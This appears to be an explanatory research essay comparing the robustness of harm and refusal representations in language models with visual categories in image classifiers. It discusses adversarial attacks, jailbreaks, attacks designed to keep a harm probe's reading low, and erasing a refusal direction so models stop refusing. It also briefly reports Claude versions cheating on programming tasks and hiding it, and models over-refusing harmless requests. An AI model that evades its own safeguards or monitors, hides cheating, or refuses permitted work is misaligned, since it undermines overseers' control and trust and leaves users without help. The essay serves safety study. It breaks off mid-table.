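# Are harmfulness concepts represented more robustly in language models than visual categories in image classifiers?

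## The claim, and four tests of whether a concept is held robustly

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories such as "cat" or "bicycle". A good one is right nearly all the time on ordinary photographs. But someone with access to the network can change the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the network will then classify it as something else with high confidence. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seem more robust in one respect. Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, and they usually refuse to provide a nerve gas recipe whether the user asks bluntly, politely, in slang or in French.

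The contrast has led some people in AI safety to hope that networks represent evaluative concepts, meaning those that carry a judgement, such as harm or honesty, more robustly than object categories. If so, safeguards based on "harmful" should be easier to build than a cat detector that nobody can fool. This idea combines several claims that experiments can check with one that they can't check directly, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

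### Activations, directions and attacks

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own list at every layer. The list depends on context, so "gas" has different activations in "how do I make nerve gas" and "my gas bill is late".

Each list marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, often thousands. A direction is an arrow in that space along which inputs with some property lie apart from inputs without it. The simplest recipe for finding one is the difference in means. Write h(x) for the activation of request x; then the direction is

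d = (average of h(x) over harmful requests) − (average of h(x) over harmless requests).

Suppose activations had only two entries, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) while harmless ones averaged (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so only the first entry distinguishes the groups. The midpoint on that entry is 3, so a new request with activation (4, 7) falls on the harmful side.

A probe is trained to do a similar job. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns a weight for each entry and labels the input "harmful" when the weighted sum passes a threshold. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test for use with directional ablation. They remove the part of the activations that lies along one direction while the network runs, and observe what changes. If u is d scaled to length one, the operation is h′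 = h − (h·u)u. In the toy case, it turns (4, 7) into (0, 7).

Researchers look for two directions in particular. The harmfulness direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not the model refuses them. The refusal direction separates requests the model refuses from those it accepts. The two can sort requests differently, since an overcautious model may refuse a harmless programming question such as "how do I kill a Python process?"

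An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err where a person would not, like the doctored cat photograph. A 2024 essay, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, explains why such inputs are easy to find. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each of the network's parameters to reduce its error. The same calculus, applied to the pixels, gives the direction to adjust the picture to increase the error. The essay adds that no program can certify an adversarial example, because a program can only search for inputs with a high error, and a person has to confirm that the result is still obviously a cat.

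A jailbreak is the language model's counterpart, a prompt written or optimised to make the model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A familiar kind puts the nerve gas question inside a fictional story. A person has to judge the outcome here too, because a rewritten prompt that no longer asks for anything dangerous is not a successful jailbreak, even if the model answers it.

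Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a fixed limit, such as a cap on how much any pixel may change. It is an upper estimate because a stronger attack may exist. An adaptive attack is designed against the specific defence in place. If a chatbot has a harm probe, for example, an adaptive attacker looks for a prompt that gets the chatbot to give a harmful recipe while keeping the probe's reading low.

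### The argument in steps

With these terms the hopeful idea becomes an argument:

1. A linear readout separates harmful from harmless requests in a language model's activations.
2. The readout keeps working when people reword the request.
3. Visual categories in image classifiers lack this stability.
4. Therefore evaluative concepts are easier to make robust than visual categories.

The premises above the "therefore" can be tested by collecting requests, fitting a probe and measuring how well it works when the requests are reworded. But the conclusion doesn't follow from those premises alone. Ordinary users reword requests without meaning to fool anybody, while the evidence that cat categories are fragile comes mostly from people who searched for the most damaging pixel change they could find. The argument therefore compares a language model in ordinary use with a classifier under attack.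 It also assumes that any difference comes from the kind of concept, when it might come from the training data or from the fact that pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts.

Still, Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives two reasons to take the argument seriously. He points out that language models are first trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they must learn very early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". He contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't have aimed human motives directly at reproductive fitness because early humans had no such concept. He also observes that researchers who look inside current models often find representations that people can understand, though he warns of serious selection effects in that evidence. Researchers publish the directions they manage to interpret. His observation makes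 a readable harm concept somewhat more plausible, but it is about representations in general and doesn't rest on measurements of harm concepts.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* questions a similar argument, that AI systems might learn human values as easily as they learn other details. Older discussions of AI risk worried that a designer would write down human values and leave one thing out, with disastrous results. Learned systems don't seem to fail in that way. Image generators don't forget that faces have nostrils, and language models put English adjectives in the right order although no programmer told them the rule. The essay replies that getting the details right on natural inputs doesn't show how these systems will behave on unnatural ones, as the cat photograph demonstrated.

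### Is the trouble in the pictures?

One explanation of adversarial examples, put forward in online debates about whether machines can learn human values, is that the datasets are too narrow. Objects in labelled photographs tend to appear against their usual backgrounds and in their usual orientation, and are seldom half hidden. A network can learn patterns that predict the labels in such a dataset without learning anything a person would call the concept of a cat. On this view, the network would come to categorize the world much as people do if it had far more images in more conditions, as well as touch and sound, and could act on things and see what happens.

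The diagnosis has some experimental support. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels looked wrong to people, and the networks still did well on ordinary test photographs. *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to comments on that work, concludes that a model may need no information that humans find meaningful to succeed on standard image datasets. So a high score on such a dataset is weak evidence that the network has the human category.

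The proposed remedy, richer data, has much less support. Richer data makes the human concept more useful, but a faint texture that predicts "cat" in a small collection of images may well predict it in a huge one, and training would then not push the network to drop it. Critics of the optimistic view grant that networks will get very good at predicting images, but say this doesn't mean they will represent two pictures as similar whenever a person would find them similar. They doubt that anyone could verify the match in situations nobody has tested. They expect the problem to be worse for values, because people disagree much more about what is good than about what a tree is.

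Image models may lack something other than data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reprints a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two long-standing writers on AI alignment. Yudkowsky expected gradient-based training to keep leaving "squiggles" in what a network learns, odd regions where the network mislabels inputs that look typical. He did not expect any feasible amount of extra computing power to remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every small variation correctly takes a bigger network, and hence more data, than classifying most of them correctly. With enough of both, he thought, training on adversarial examples would probably work. The essay leans tentatively towards Christiano's view.

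The dataset explanation is a problem for the hopeful argument, even though the two seem to support each other. If cat categories are fragile because photo collections are poor, and harm concepts are robust because human writing is rich, then the difference comes from the training data and tells us nothing about evaluative concepts as such. An evaluative concept learned from a poor dataset would be just as fragile as a cat category, and a cat category learned from a rich dataset might be robust.

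### Good enough, though not human

Carlsmith's argument is different from the argument in steps, though the two are easy to confuse. He uses image classifiers as an encouraging example. Their weakness to adversarial examples shows that they process pictures in a somewhat inhuman way, he says, yet they can be reliable enough in real use, including on photographs unlike their training set. He hopes for something similar from AI systems that must follow instructions safely, but he doesn't claim that models represent harm more robustly than classifiers represent cats. He is responding to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that training will leave AI systems with a messy mix of alien drives and that powerful systems of this sort would be fatal.

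Carlsmith imagines one AI constrained by honesty and another constrained by "schmonesty", an invented concept that agrees with honesty in all of training and testing but differs from it in certain other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if it actually meets some of those cases and the difference makes it act dangerously. People's concepts also differ in this way. Bob's idea of honesty differs from Sally's in outlandish hypotheticals, but that alone is no reason to expect him to lie where she wouldn't. Carlsmith also thinks that how closely a concept must match the human one depends on how it is used. Sorting unfamiliar cat pictures requires a less close match than producing the most cat-like image possible, because the second task pushes the concept to its extremes. A rule such as "reject harmful actions" works like a filter, so he expects it to tolerate more error than a goal that a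 system maximises.

He concedes that inhuman concepts add uncertainty about how a system will behave in new cases, and that an AI that could destroy the world has to meet a far higher standard than an image model. He also says he is no expert on the empirical evidence about image classifiers.

The weak point in Carlsmith's standard here is the phrase "situations it actually meets". A public chatbot meets whatever its users type, and some users look for prompts that get past the filter. The model isn't maximising anything, but these attackers are optimising against the filter. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the general worry that a function that is right virtually always on natural inputs isn't safe once it steers a huge search for unnatural ones. Carlsmith's standard may suit a system that works privately on tasks its owners choose, but a safeguard that strangers can probe at leisure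 is only "good enough" if it also holds up under attack.

### Knowing and caring

A separate objection would apply even if a model's concept of harm were perfect. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes between what an AI knows and what it cares about. An AI can know that a behavior causes harm without being motivated to act on that knowledge. The page notes that Anthropic's Claude will say cheating is wrong when asked in the abstract, yet users have caught versions of it cheating on programming tasks and then trying to hide it.

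Here, a model "knows" that a request is harmful if that information is in its activations or can be obtained by asking it. It "cares" to the extent that the information determines what it does next. Carlsmith accepts that a model can know without caring. He thinks only that an early grasp of human concepts makes it more likely that those concepts will shape what a system does. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* likewise calls having the right concept necessary but not sufficient for doing the right thing.

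*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further and doubts that training instils harmlessness at all. It predicts a brittle proxy, one that coincides with harmlessness in training and drifts away from it elsewhere, much as human desires once led to children and now coexist with birth control. This prediction rests on analogy, and according to the page, nobody could read Claude's internals well enough to check it as of mid-2025. Whether or not the prediction is right, the distinction between knowing and caring is a reason not to assume that a model will refuse just because a probe can read harm in its internals.

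### Four tests

A concept can be robust to some changes and fail badly under others, so a claim of robustness needs to specify the changes. Much of the disagreement over whether values are "fragile" comes from people having different changes in mind. Four tests apply to both harmfulness concepts and visual categories.

| Test | "Cat" in an image classifier | "Harmful" in a language model |
|---|---|---|
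| Readability | A linear probe separates cat photographs from the rest | A linear probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones |
| Ordinary variation | Bad light, an odd angle, a different source of photographs | Slang, another language, a long and rambling message |
| Adversarial inputs | Pixel changes optimised to alter the label | Jailbreaks, and prompts optimised to mislead the probe |
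| Changes to the model | Ablation of a direction, or further training | Ablation of a direction, or further training |

Passing the readability test is weak evidence that a concept will hold up under ordinary variation, because a probe relies on whatever difference most easily separates its two groups of examples. If all the harmful examples are about weapons and all the harmless ones are about cooking, the probe may find a direction for weapons. It would then score well on new examples from the same collection but miss a request for help stalking a former partner.

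Ordinary variation tests a classifier's average performance and adversarial inputs test its worst case, so a classifier can handle the first well and still fail on the second. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training points, the network made no mistakes on ten million samples. But its boundary was wrong along most of its axes, so it would assign some points on each sphere to the other. Random sampling almost never hits such points, but an attacker who follows the gradient can find them. Real image categories also have boundaries of this sort because of their geometry. Conversely, a classifier that withstands every tiny pixel change may still misclassify a cat in fog, because fog alters the picture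 far more than those changes do.

None of this covers changes to the model itself. Someone who has the network's parameters can alter the network instead of only choosing its inputs. A model that withstood every prompt anyone tried might comply after someone ablates one direction or trains it briefly on a few bad examples. This matters most for models that anyone can download. It also matters to developers, who keep training their systems for new purposes and want the old safeguards to survive.

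Each of these tests can target the concept or the behaviour that depends on it, and the results may differ. The two nearly coincide in an image classifier, because its only output is the label. A language model's activations may mark a request as harmful while the model complies anyway, in which case only the concept has survived. The model may also refuse a jailbreak that a harm probe misclassifies as harmless, because of some cruder habit such as refusing anything that mentions nerve gas.

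Jailbreaks show why the distinction is hard to settle from a model's output. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers two accounts of what a jailbreak does. It might change the model's preferences, or it might leave them alone and get the model to play a character who doesn't mind giving out harmful recipes. The page favours the role-playing account but presents it as a guess. On either account, the model could still represent the request as harmful, and the transcript would look the same whether or not it did.

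So a fair comparison has to be between two internal readings or between two outputs. A probe that still detects harm during a jailbreak should be compared with a probe on the image classifier's inner layers under an equally strong attack, not with the classifier's wrong label. Whether the internal reading or the output matters more depends on the safeguard. A separate monitor that uses the internal reading can still flag a dangerous request when the model recognises the harm but complies, as long as the reading stays accurate, whereas a safeguard that relies on the model's own refusals fails in that case.

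## How image classifiers hold a visual category, and why small pixel changes move it

An image classifier passes the readability test by construction. Its earlier layers turn a picture x into a list of activations h(x), and its last layer stores one list of weights for each class. To score "cat", the network multiplies each activation by the matching cat weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. It does the same for every other class and outputs the class with the highest score. So the cat weights are a direction in activation space. The last layer is in effect a set of linear probes, one per class, trained together with the rest of the network.

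Suppose a picture has the two-entry activation (2, 1), the cat weights are (3, 0), the dog weights are (0, 4) and the constants are zero. "Cat" scores 6 and "dog" scores 4, so the network outputs "cat". Subtracting the dog weights from the cat weights gives (3, −4), a direction that separates cats from dogs. The picture's reading along this direction is 2, which is the lead of "cat" over the runner-up and is called the margin.

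The class weights determine the label, so no ablation test is needed to show that the network uses the features they measure, as it would be for a harm probe.

### Neural collapse

The categories can also be remarkably tidy. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven standard image collections, and kept going long after the networks had all but stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. Four things happened together, which they named neural collapse:

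- The activations of all the training pictures in a class shrank towards a single point, the class average.
- The class averages, measured from the average of all pictures, moved to equal lengths and spread as far apart in angle as they could. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes any two averages lie about 96 degrees apart.
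- The weights for each class lined up with its class average.
- The network's decision came down to picking the class with the nearest average.

If the class weights line up with the average activations, then the difference in means, the cat average minus the dog average, points in the same direction as the cat weights minus the dog weights. A researcher could then find the direction the last layer uses to separate cats from dogs by averaging activations, without knowing the layer's weights.

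A visual category with this geometry is very easy to read from the network. Papyan and colleagues argued that the geometry should protect the network against random noise and adversarial changes, and they measured rising robustness late in training.

Real networks often fall short of this ideal. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that the collapse happens on training pictures but not on new ones. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of it within a normal number of training steps, on two image collections and two text collections. One of the text collections, CivilComments, consists of online comments labelled for toxicity, so this finding covers an evaluative category too. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), standard training does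 not enforce the pattern. Fully collapsed networks are still a useful test of the hopeful argument, because they should be robust if tidy, linearly readable categories are enough for robustness.

### How a small change crosses a wide margin

A short calculation shows why they need not be. Write the margin of "cat" over "dog" as

s(x) = w·h(x) + b,

where w is the difference between the two classes' weights and b the difference between their constants. The attacker can't touch w or b. What the attacker controls is the picture, so the important quantity is how fast s moves when pixel values change. Let g₁ be the gradient of s for the first pixel value, meaning the rate at which s rises as that value rises, and so on for the others. For a small change δ,

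s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + g₃δ₃ + …

Suppose no value may change by more than ε. The most damaging choice is to move every value by the full ε, downwards where its gradient is positive and upwards where it is negative. Every term then pulls the same way:

largest drop in s ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃| + …).

CIFAR-10, the dataset most often used for this work, contains small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, dog, horse and truck. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual limit on the change to each number is ε = 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps on a screen. Suppose, for illustration, that the margin's gradients average 0.05 in absolute size, so that their absolute values add up to 153.6. Changing every number by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the margin then reduces it by about 153.6 × 8/255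 ≈ 4.8. That is enough to make the classifier label a cat as a dog if cat led dog by a margin of 3.

Each pixel value contributed less than 0.002, but the attacker chose the direction of each change so that all 3,072 contributions added up. If the attacker had changed each value by the same amount but chosen the signs at random, most of the contributions would have canceled. The total would then typically be about 0.09, because random sums grow with the square root of the number of terms. Choosing the signs deliberately makes the same amount of change about 55 times as effective. This is why a classifier can correctly label a grainy photograph and still fail on an altered one that looks cleaner.

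The label flips when ε reaches roughly the margin divided by the sum of the absolute gradients, which here is 3/153.6, or about 5 brightness steps. A bigger margin therefore doesn't help by itself. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the margin from 3 to 30, but it also makes every gradient ten times larger, so the same attack still works.

Researchers usually show that a concept is readable by measuring a probe's accuracy, or the distance between two clusters, from activations on a fixed set of inputs. Neither measurement includes this ratio. The gradients depend on how all the layers below the probe respond when the input changes, so a probe with perfect accuracy can have gradients of any size. A harm probe has the same form, s(x) = w·h(x) + b, so its accuracy doesn't measure its sensitivity either. The calculation doesn't carry over to text, though, because nobody can change a word by 3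 per cent, and an attacker has to search over whole tokens instead.

The formula also treats the network as linear near the picture. Because real networks are nonlinear, practical attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### What an attack does to the clusters

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of attack on collapsed networks in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two common types of network until the activations for each class had clustered around the class average, then altered the training pictures themselves. Random noise of comparable size barely disturbed the clusters. A ten-step gradient attack with the limit of 8/255 reduced accuracy to zero, and the attacked pictures no longer clustered by their true class.

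The activations had, however, moved to the clusters of other classes, which Su and colleagues call cluster leaping. They regrouped the pictures by the wrong label each had received and compared the new average activations with the original ones. The average for pictures now labelled "dog" pointed in nearly the same direction as the original dog average. When the researchers chose the wrong label themselves, the attack worked on every picture, and the activations again landed around the chosen class's average, though less tightly packed and at more varied distances from the centre.

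When an attack makes a classifier label an image of a cat as a dog, the image's last-layer activations look much like those of a somewhat untypical dog. They don't fall in the empty space between clusters, where someone monitoring the network's internals could flag them as odd. The network computes its label from these activations, so when the label is wrong, a category read from the activations must be wrong too.

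The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the current network at every step and then trains it to label the attacked pictures correctly. Su and colleagues found that networks trained this way also show neural collapse, with attacked and clean pictures gathering around the same averages. A variant called TRADES, which penalises a network for giving different predictions on the clean and attacked versions of a picture, also produces robust networks, but these showed no neural collapse, and their clusters were roughly ten times as spread out. Tight clusters are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on a training method that deliberately tightens clusters, draws the same conclusion from this work and treats robustness as something to measure separately.

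Papyan and colleagues' finding still holds in a weaker form. A network can become harder to fool as training continues and still misclassify every image under a full-strength attack.

### Earlier layers, and probes for simpler concepts

The attack has much less effect on the network's early layers. Su and colleagues built a crude classifier from the early layers of an undefended network, assigning each picture to the class whose average activations were closest to its own. It still classified about 40 per cent of the attacked pictures correctly, although the network's own output got none right.

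A small exploratory experiment with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, found a similar pattern for concepts simpler than a class. The researchers labelled pictures of 36 kinds of fruit and vegetable for colours, shapes and backgrounds. They trained a linear probe for each concept at each layer of CLIP's image encoder, then attacked a classifier built on that encoder.

When the researchers altered an image of a lemon until the classifier output "tomato", the probe reading for "ovaloid" fell at the last layer and the reading for "sphere" rose. The "sphere" reading didn't change at the first layer or a middle one. When they turned a lemon into a banana, the reading for "yellow" didn't change at any layer they examined, presumably because both fruits are yellow. The attack seems to have changed the concepts that distinguish the two fruits but not the one they share.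 The researchers suggested detecting attacks by flagging any image on which early and late probes disagree, which would take little computation.

They said the work was preliminary. It rested on a few worked examples, and they weren't fully confident that each probe measured the concept it was named after. The late appearance of "sphere" could be an artefact of the labelling. The method also needs somebody to list and label the relevant concepts in advance.

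Both this alarm and the early-layer classifier were tested only against attackers who targeted the final label and had no reason to disturb the lower layers. An adaptive attacker who knew about the alarm would search for pixel changes that flip the label while keeping the early probes in agreement with the late ones. Early layers have gradients too, and the calculation above applies to a probe at any depth. The early-layer figure of 40 per cent was measured against an attacker who ignored those layers, which is a much easier test than the one applied to the final label.

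### How much of image space a category takes up

The margin calculation concerns one image at a time, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) consider all possible images in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a preprint from March. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images x with pixel values between 0 and 1, recognizable or not, for which the network gives class c a probability p(c | x) above 0.9.

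To explore the set, they start from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They compute the gradient of the log-probability of "cat", take a step that raises that probability, and clip any pixel value outside the range. They repeat this until the probability passes 0.9 and keep the result as one sample. They use up to a million samples to estimate, in two ways, how many dimensions the set spreads across.

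The participation ratio starts from the variance of the samples along each of their principal axes, λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally along two axes and not at all along the rest, the ratio is (1 + 1)²/(1 + 1) = 2. If the variances along those two axes are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is along one axis. If the samples vary equally along all 3,072 axes, the ratio is 3,072.

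The other measure divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. On a line, half of these ratios exceed 2. In twenty dimensions, half exceed only about 1.035, because in high dimensions the nearest neighbours are all nearly equally far away. In d dimensions, half exceed 2^(1/d), so d can be estimated from the distribution of ratios. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so the large estimates are lower bounds.

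For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78 per cent accuracy on clean pictures and a robust accuracy of zero, the neighbour method gave at least 500 dimensions, against about 20 for natural photographs of the same classes. The participation ratios are further apart still:

| Network | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio, network's category | Participation ratio, natural photographs |
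|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Ordinary classifier, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues used the similarity between an image and a written prompt, such as "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. The manifold for the random letters was as large as the one for the bedroom, and the samples for both looked like static. Training on a large, varied set of captioned pictures had evidently not fixed the problem, which is some evidence against the view that narrow datasets cause it.

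Salvatore and colleagues set the CLIP threshold at a similarity of 0.6, but real photographs reach only about 0.3 against a short prompt such as "an image of a cat". The typical cat photograph therefore lies outside CLIP's "cat" manifold as they define it. They chose a strict threshold to exclude images that match every prompt slightly, but their result applies to images that match the prompt far better than any ordinary photograph does.

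The comparison with natural photographs also makes people's category look a little narrower than it is, because people recognise cats in grainy or colour-inverted photographs and in charcoal sketches. Strictly speaking, a network's manifold has full dimension if it contains any image at all, since an image classified with 95 per cent confidence stays above 90 per cent when every pixel changes very slightly. The measures therefore describe how widely the samples spread. Even with these allowances, these networks classify static as "cat" with high confidence, which people do not do.

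Salvatore and colleagues think this explains adversarial examples. If the "dog" region reaches into nearly every part of image space, any picture of a cat must lie close to some piece of it. They make the idea precise in a toy model that replaces the manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random among images with D pixel values. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

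(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is a kind of average radius. The first term falls steadily to zero as d rises to D. In their simulation with 3,072 pixel values, the squared distance drops from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

This shows the trend but not a working attack. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 can cover a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, far short of 50. Dimension alone doesn't determine the distance, as Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge. A tiny ball, for example, has full dimension but lies far from almost everything. They chose radii for their ellipsoids that roughly matched the estimated volume of a real network's manifold, but a real manifold needn't be an ellipsoid.

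The argument rests mainly on measurements of 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to above 70 per cent. These tested two predictions, that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional manifolds and that the manifolds would lie farther from a random starting image. Both held. The squared distance was around 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest. Distances from natural photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. A smaller set of ImageNet networks also showed both trends.

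The two results are less independent than they look. With an undefended network, the search barely has to alter the starting noise, so the samples still look like noise. Pure noise varies equally along every axis, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. The figure of 3,060 therefore partly reflects how little the noise had to change to become a "cat" to the network. The 18 networks also differ in their training, so the correlation can't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. Adversarial training may both lower the dimension and increase robustness.

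The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250, against 10 for natural photographs, but the ratios varied by class. In a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, the lowest were for deer (80), dog (133) and horse (140), and gradient ascent from noise on those classes produced recognisable pictures of the animals. A network with 43 per cent robust accuracy, whose ratios ran from about 1,400 to 3,000, produced only noise. The pictures are perhaps more informative than the dimension counts, because they show that a category closer to the human one in dimension also begins to resemble it in content.

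General resemblance to people, as distinct from a closer match to the human category, only weakly predicts robustness. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure how closely a model matches primate brain recordings or human behaviour. Average similarity to brain recordings accounted for at most 13 per cent of the differences in robust accuracy, and average similarity to human behaviour for about 7 per cent. Some individual benchmarks predicted robust accuracy much better, particularly those about how a model handles texture and shape, so if resemblance to people does protect a network, it must be resemblance in specific respects. The study used weak attacks, with limits of 1/255 or less, so that undefended models would still differ from one another.

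Salvatore and colleagues measured only vision models and leave language to future work, so their study gives no matching number for harmful text. They expect language models to behave similarly, with exponentially many gibberish token sequences that each give some chosen next token a high probability. But the probability of a next token doesn't show whether a model's internals mark the text as harmful. Testing the hopeful argument would require measuring how much nonsense those internals mark as harmful, or how much dangerous text they mark as harmless.

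### The best classifiers so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In early April 2026, the highest reliable accuracy for CIFAR-10 at the limit of 8/255 was 73.71 per cent, from a network published in 2024 that classifies 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the highest robust accuracy listed was 42.66 per cent.

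These figures are upper estimates, as another entry on the CIFAR-10 list shows. An add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the activations, raised the 2024 network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28 per cent. An attack adapted to the add-on reduced that to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the network's score without the add-on.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with undefended ones of the same architecture. Every robust network was less accurate on clean images than its undefended counterpart, with gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points in the directly matched pairs.

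The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). To find out whether more scale would solve the problem, they trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. Bigger networks and more and better data all helped. But the curves level off near 90 per cent, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate as some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Scale did help on CIFAR-10, as Christiano guessed, but matching humans with the methods of 2024 would take far more computation than is feasible, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

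The figure of 90 per cent for human accuracy is a rough estimate. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong and had three members of the research team classify them. The three got roughly two thirds right. If they would also have got right every picture the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46 per cent. This estimate doesn't measure how people would do on pictures optimised to fool them, since the attacks were aimed at the network.

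Many of the errors came from flaws in the pictures themselves. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or had drawn a different one. For 39 per cent of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. An attack can make an undefended network output "dog" for a picture that is still plainly a cat, but fooling a well-defended network sometimes requires changing the object so much that the original label is no longer correct. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46 per cent, which leaves a gap of about 17 points on ten familiar categories.

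## How harmfulness and refusal directions are found, and what erasing them shows

An image classifier has an output for "cat", and the weights behind that output give a direction for the category. A language model scores possible next tokens, and none of those scores measures whether a request is harmful, so researchers have to construct a harm direction from examples. The direction they get depends on which requests they compare, which token's activations they read, and how they choose among the candidate directions.

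### One direction that turns refusal on and off

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction in 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.

Arditi and colleagues read the activations just after the user's message, at the fixed markers that chat software inserts to show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The model processes these markers before it writes anything. They computed a difference in means for each of these markers at each layer, which gave them many candidate directions per model. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that was best at removing refusals when erased and causing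 them when added, with little other effect.

They then ran two tests on new requests. In the first, they added the direction to the activations of harmless requests at one layer, and the models began to refuse them. In the second, they erased the direction at every layer and token while the models processed 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these before, but most of the refusals disappeared once the direction was erased. So the models use this direction, which a probe alone could not have shown.

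Erasing the direction otherwise changed the models little. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of those questions, such as those about conspiracies and stereotypes, are similar to requests that models normally refuse.

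Erasing the refusal direction removes most refusals, but some don't depend on it. When *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the experiment, erasing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent and left refusals of harmless ones at zero. In Arditi and colleagues' own tests, three Llama 2 models running with their developer's standard safety instructions gave harmful answers to fewer than a quarter of the requests even after erasure.

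The "refusal direction" may not represent refusal itself. The method for finding it compares harmful with harmless instructions, and a well-trained chat model refuses nearly all of the first group and answers nearly all of the second, so the average difference between the groups could reflect harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for what it does, and they say it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple meaning.

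### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

To separate harm from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "strangle" options, a kind of financial trade. The models were versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

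When the researchers left out the closing markers, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 100 to 85 per cent in Llama 2, from 96 to 59 in Llama 3 and from 98 to 81 in Qwen2. This suggested that a model forms much of its refusal while processing the markers, after it has read the request. So they compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, right before the reply. The model can draw on the entire request at either token.

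At each token and layer they computed two averages, one over harmful requests that the model refused and one over harmless requests that it accepted. They scored every other request by which average its activation h resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless).

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A request with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A positive score puts the request with the refused harmful ones, and a negative score puts it with the accepted harmless ones.

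The mismatched requests changed sides between the two tokens:

| Request | Last token of the instruction | Last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
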